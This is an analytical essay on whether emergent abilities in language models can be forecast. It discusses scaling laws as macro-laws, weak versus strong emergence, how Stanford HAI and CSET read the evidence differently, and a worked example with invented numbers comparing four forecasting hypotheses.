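Without a proof, we have to rely on evidence that people have looked hard for shortcuts and failed, and that evidence is mixed. Physicists have derived one large-scale feature of a network's weights from the rules of training, although that feature isn't an ability. But Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic who found that the mechanisms behind even simple responses could apparently be described faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". This suggests that short descriptions of language models are hard to find, though the researchers studied models that had already been trained.

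### Scaling laws as macro-laws

Even if training is irreducible, a forecaster may not need a shortcut. We can be sure that 2-2 Life will spread without knowing which cells will be live, because we have a macro-law. Scaling laws could be macro-laws for language models. Researchers found them by training many models rather than by deriving them from the arithmetic of individual neurons. OpenAI nevertheless used one to forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models.

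Researchers keep the architecture and data fixed, vary the model's size, and see what changes. This is much like the method Broad describes for chemistry.

Other sciences rely on such laws all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can understand tornadoes well without knowing any particle physics. Weak emergentists take this kind of success as a reason to believe that tornadoes, cells and organisms are as real as particles.

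Krakauer and colleagues question what it means to say that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted", since on their definition emergence makes prediction easier. For example, engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics, and economists can forecast recessions, imperfectly, from unemployment and interest rates without following every worker. Wei and colleagues use "emergent" in almost the opposite way, for abilities that nobody could have forecast.

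Bedau's work suggests that a regularity is a robust macro-law, rather than an accident, if it would still hold with different small-scale details. For a language model, the obvious check is to train it again with another random seed. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, regularities in the loss on ordinary text held across seeds, but regularities in abilities often did not. Near the size at which an ability starts to appear, the best available macro-law would be statistical, like an estimate of how often random patterns in the Game of Life quickly produce gliders.

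The main objection to relying on macro-laws is that they cover only quantities someone has measured. Researchers can't use a scaling law for loss to predict how well a model will do addition until they have compared loss with performance on addition. CSET makes this point about capabilities that nobody thought to measure.

CSET's example is an experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Groups of researchers, some with a model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans. The model didn't seem to help. Trials of this kind took almost a year after GPT-4's release to develop and carry out. Repeating the experiment at many model sizes would be slow and expensive, and it isn't obvious what simpler, continuous score could replace it.

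Forecasters who have no macro-law for an ability have to wait for a first case, much as Broad's chemists did, even though the ability isn't strongly emergent. Broad wrote that, whatever the truth about emergence, chemists and physiologists are "forced in practice to behave as if" the things they study have emergent properties. He also thought chemistry would presumably have made the same progress up to then even if no mechanistic explanation had been possible.

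That was reasonable in 1925, but it understates how much the difference can matter later. Quantum mechanics soon explained chemical bonding, and chemists could then calculate some properties that they could previously learn only from samples. Those calculations could not have worked if the properties had been strongly emergent. Broad saw the value of searching for mechanisms, since even a failed attempt usually teaches people something.

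The same reasoning supports research on how networks work inside. Howe could forecast induction heads because earlier researchers had worked out how they form. Weak emergence doesn't guarantee that other abilities will have useful precursors, but it does mean there is a mechanism to find. This seems the best reason for a forecaster to care about the distinction.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

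Two institutions that reject strong emergence in language models have reached very different conclusions about forecasting. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) is the more optimistic. It published an article about Schaeffer and colleagues' metric argument less than two weeks after their paper appeared.

Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) infers from the metric argument that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). It quotes Schaeffer as saying that if such an AI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". By then, more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because larger models were unpredictable.

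Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth curves by giving partial credit on tasks such as arithmetic, where each question has a known answer. It does not follow that general intelligence can be forecast in the same way, because it has no agreed answer to compare with a model's output, and it is unclear what a forecaster would give partial credit for. Even in arithmetic, they found the smooth curve after others had reported the jump.

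The article also conflates the two meanings of emergence. Schaeffer says there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts", but his experiments compared large models with small ones, not any model with its parts. He was lead author on the 2024 paper about why performance on multiple-choice tests had remained so hard to predict.

CSET is more cautious in its advice to policymakers. It reports that the House Science Committee described the work of Wei and colleagues as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". CSET says that surprising abilities are neither magical nor inexplicable and that methods of prediction have improved, but it stresses that predicting abilities in advance is still an unsolved problem. Sudden gains in dangerous abilities are especially risky because they may leave too little time to prepare, so CSET recommends much more research on measuring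 and predicting what models can do, including their effects outside benchmarks.

Its evidence includes forecasting competitions that Jacob Steinhardt ran. In 2021, forecasters greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks in 2022. Their 2022 forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. Similarly, people have since often underestimated a new rate of progress, then made better forecasts once they knew about it.

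CSET's conclusion is better supported. The two positions differ on how useful continuous metrics will be for tasks that nobody has yet measured, and this disagreement has nothing to do with strong emergence.

More recent work on emergence doesn't settle the question. If Havlík were right that abilities are irreducible in principle, forecasters could expect little help from studying networks. The short descriptions that Krakauer and colleagues look for would help forecasters a great deal, but nobody has yet clearly found one in a language model.

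### One ability, four forecasts

Suppose a developer has trained three models, with relative sizes of 1, 10 and 100, and is about to train a fourth with a size of 1,000. The test is to decode 200 messages in a cipher. Each answer is ten tokens long, and only a completely correct answer counts. All three models have scored zero. The table shows what the developer should forecast for the fourth model's score under four hypotheses (all the numbers are invented).

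| Hypothesis | Forecast for the fourth model | What the forecast requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring artefact | About 5% | The probabilities that the first three models gave to the right tokens |
| Random jump between seeds | A 38% chance of scoring about 90%, otherwise zero | Many small models trained with different seeds |
| Loss threshold | Above zero if the threshold is above a loss of 2.0, otherwise zero | An estimate of the threshold |
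| Strong emergence | No basis for a forecast | An earlier case of the ability |

If the zeros are a scoring artefact, the models have been improving all along. The developer finds that the loss per token on the correct answers is 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6 for the three models. The loss has halved with each tenfold increase in size, so it should be 0.3 for the fourth model. The chance of getting all ten tokens right is then e⁻³, or about 5%. The same calculation gives the third model a success rate of 0.25%, so it had about a 60% chance of getting none of the 200 messages right. A fifth model, ten times larger again, should score about 22%.

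If the ability depends on the seed, the developer learns very little from a single run at each size. Suppose successful models decode 90% of the messages and the others decode none. The developer trains 50 models at each of the two smallest sizes, and one succeeds at size 1 and three at size 10. If the trend in log-odds continued, 17% of models would succeed at size 100 and 38% at size 1,000.

The average forecast is about 35%, but the fourth model will almost certainly not get that score. Four successes in 100 runs are also little evidence, so the 38% figure could be badly wrong. If cost is proportional to size, checking the trend with 50 runs at size 100 would cost five times as much as training the fourth model.

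Under the third hypothesis, the ability appears only when the loss on ordinary text falls below some threshold. The three models have losses of 4.1, 2.9 and 2.3, and a scaling law gives 2.0 for the fourth. If the threshold is 2.2, the ability will begin to appear at a size of about 180, and the fourth model should have some of it. If the threshold is 1.9, the ability will not appear until a size of about 3,800. Partial credit doesn't help locate the threshold, because the models do no better than chance on the cipher until they cross it. The developer would need another way to estimate the threshold, such as the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues.

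If the ability is strongly emergent, calculation could even mislead the developer. Someone who worked through the fourth model's arithmetic by hand would predict that the model would answer incorrectly, but the computer would produce correct answers. Before the first success, though, a developer who believed the ability was strongly emergent would be no worse off than one who believed in a threshold but had no estimate of it. Both would have three scores of zero and no way to tell whether the fourth would be different.

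Their positions would differ once the fourth model succeeded. Under the threshold hypothesis, other models trained on the same data should gain the ability at about the same loss. Under strong emergence, the developer could expect an exact copy of the successful model to decode the cipher too, but wouldn't know whether a model with different weights would. Similarly, Broad's chemists couldn't predict the properties of other silver compounds from what they knew about silver chloride.

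The first three hypotheses are all compatible with weak emergence, so a developer who has ruled out strong emergence still doesn't know whether to expect a score of 5%, 90% or zero.
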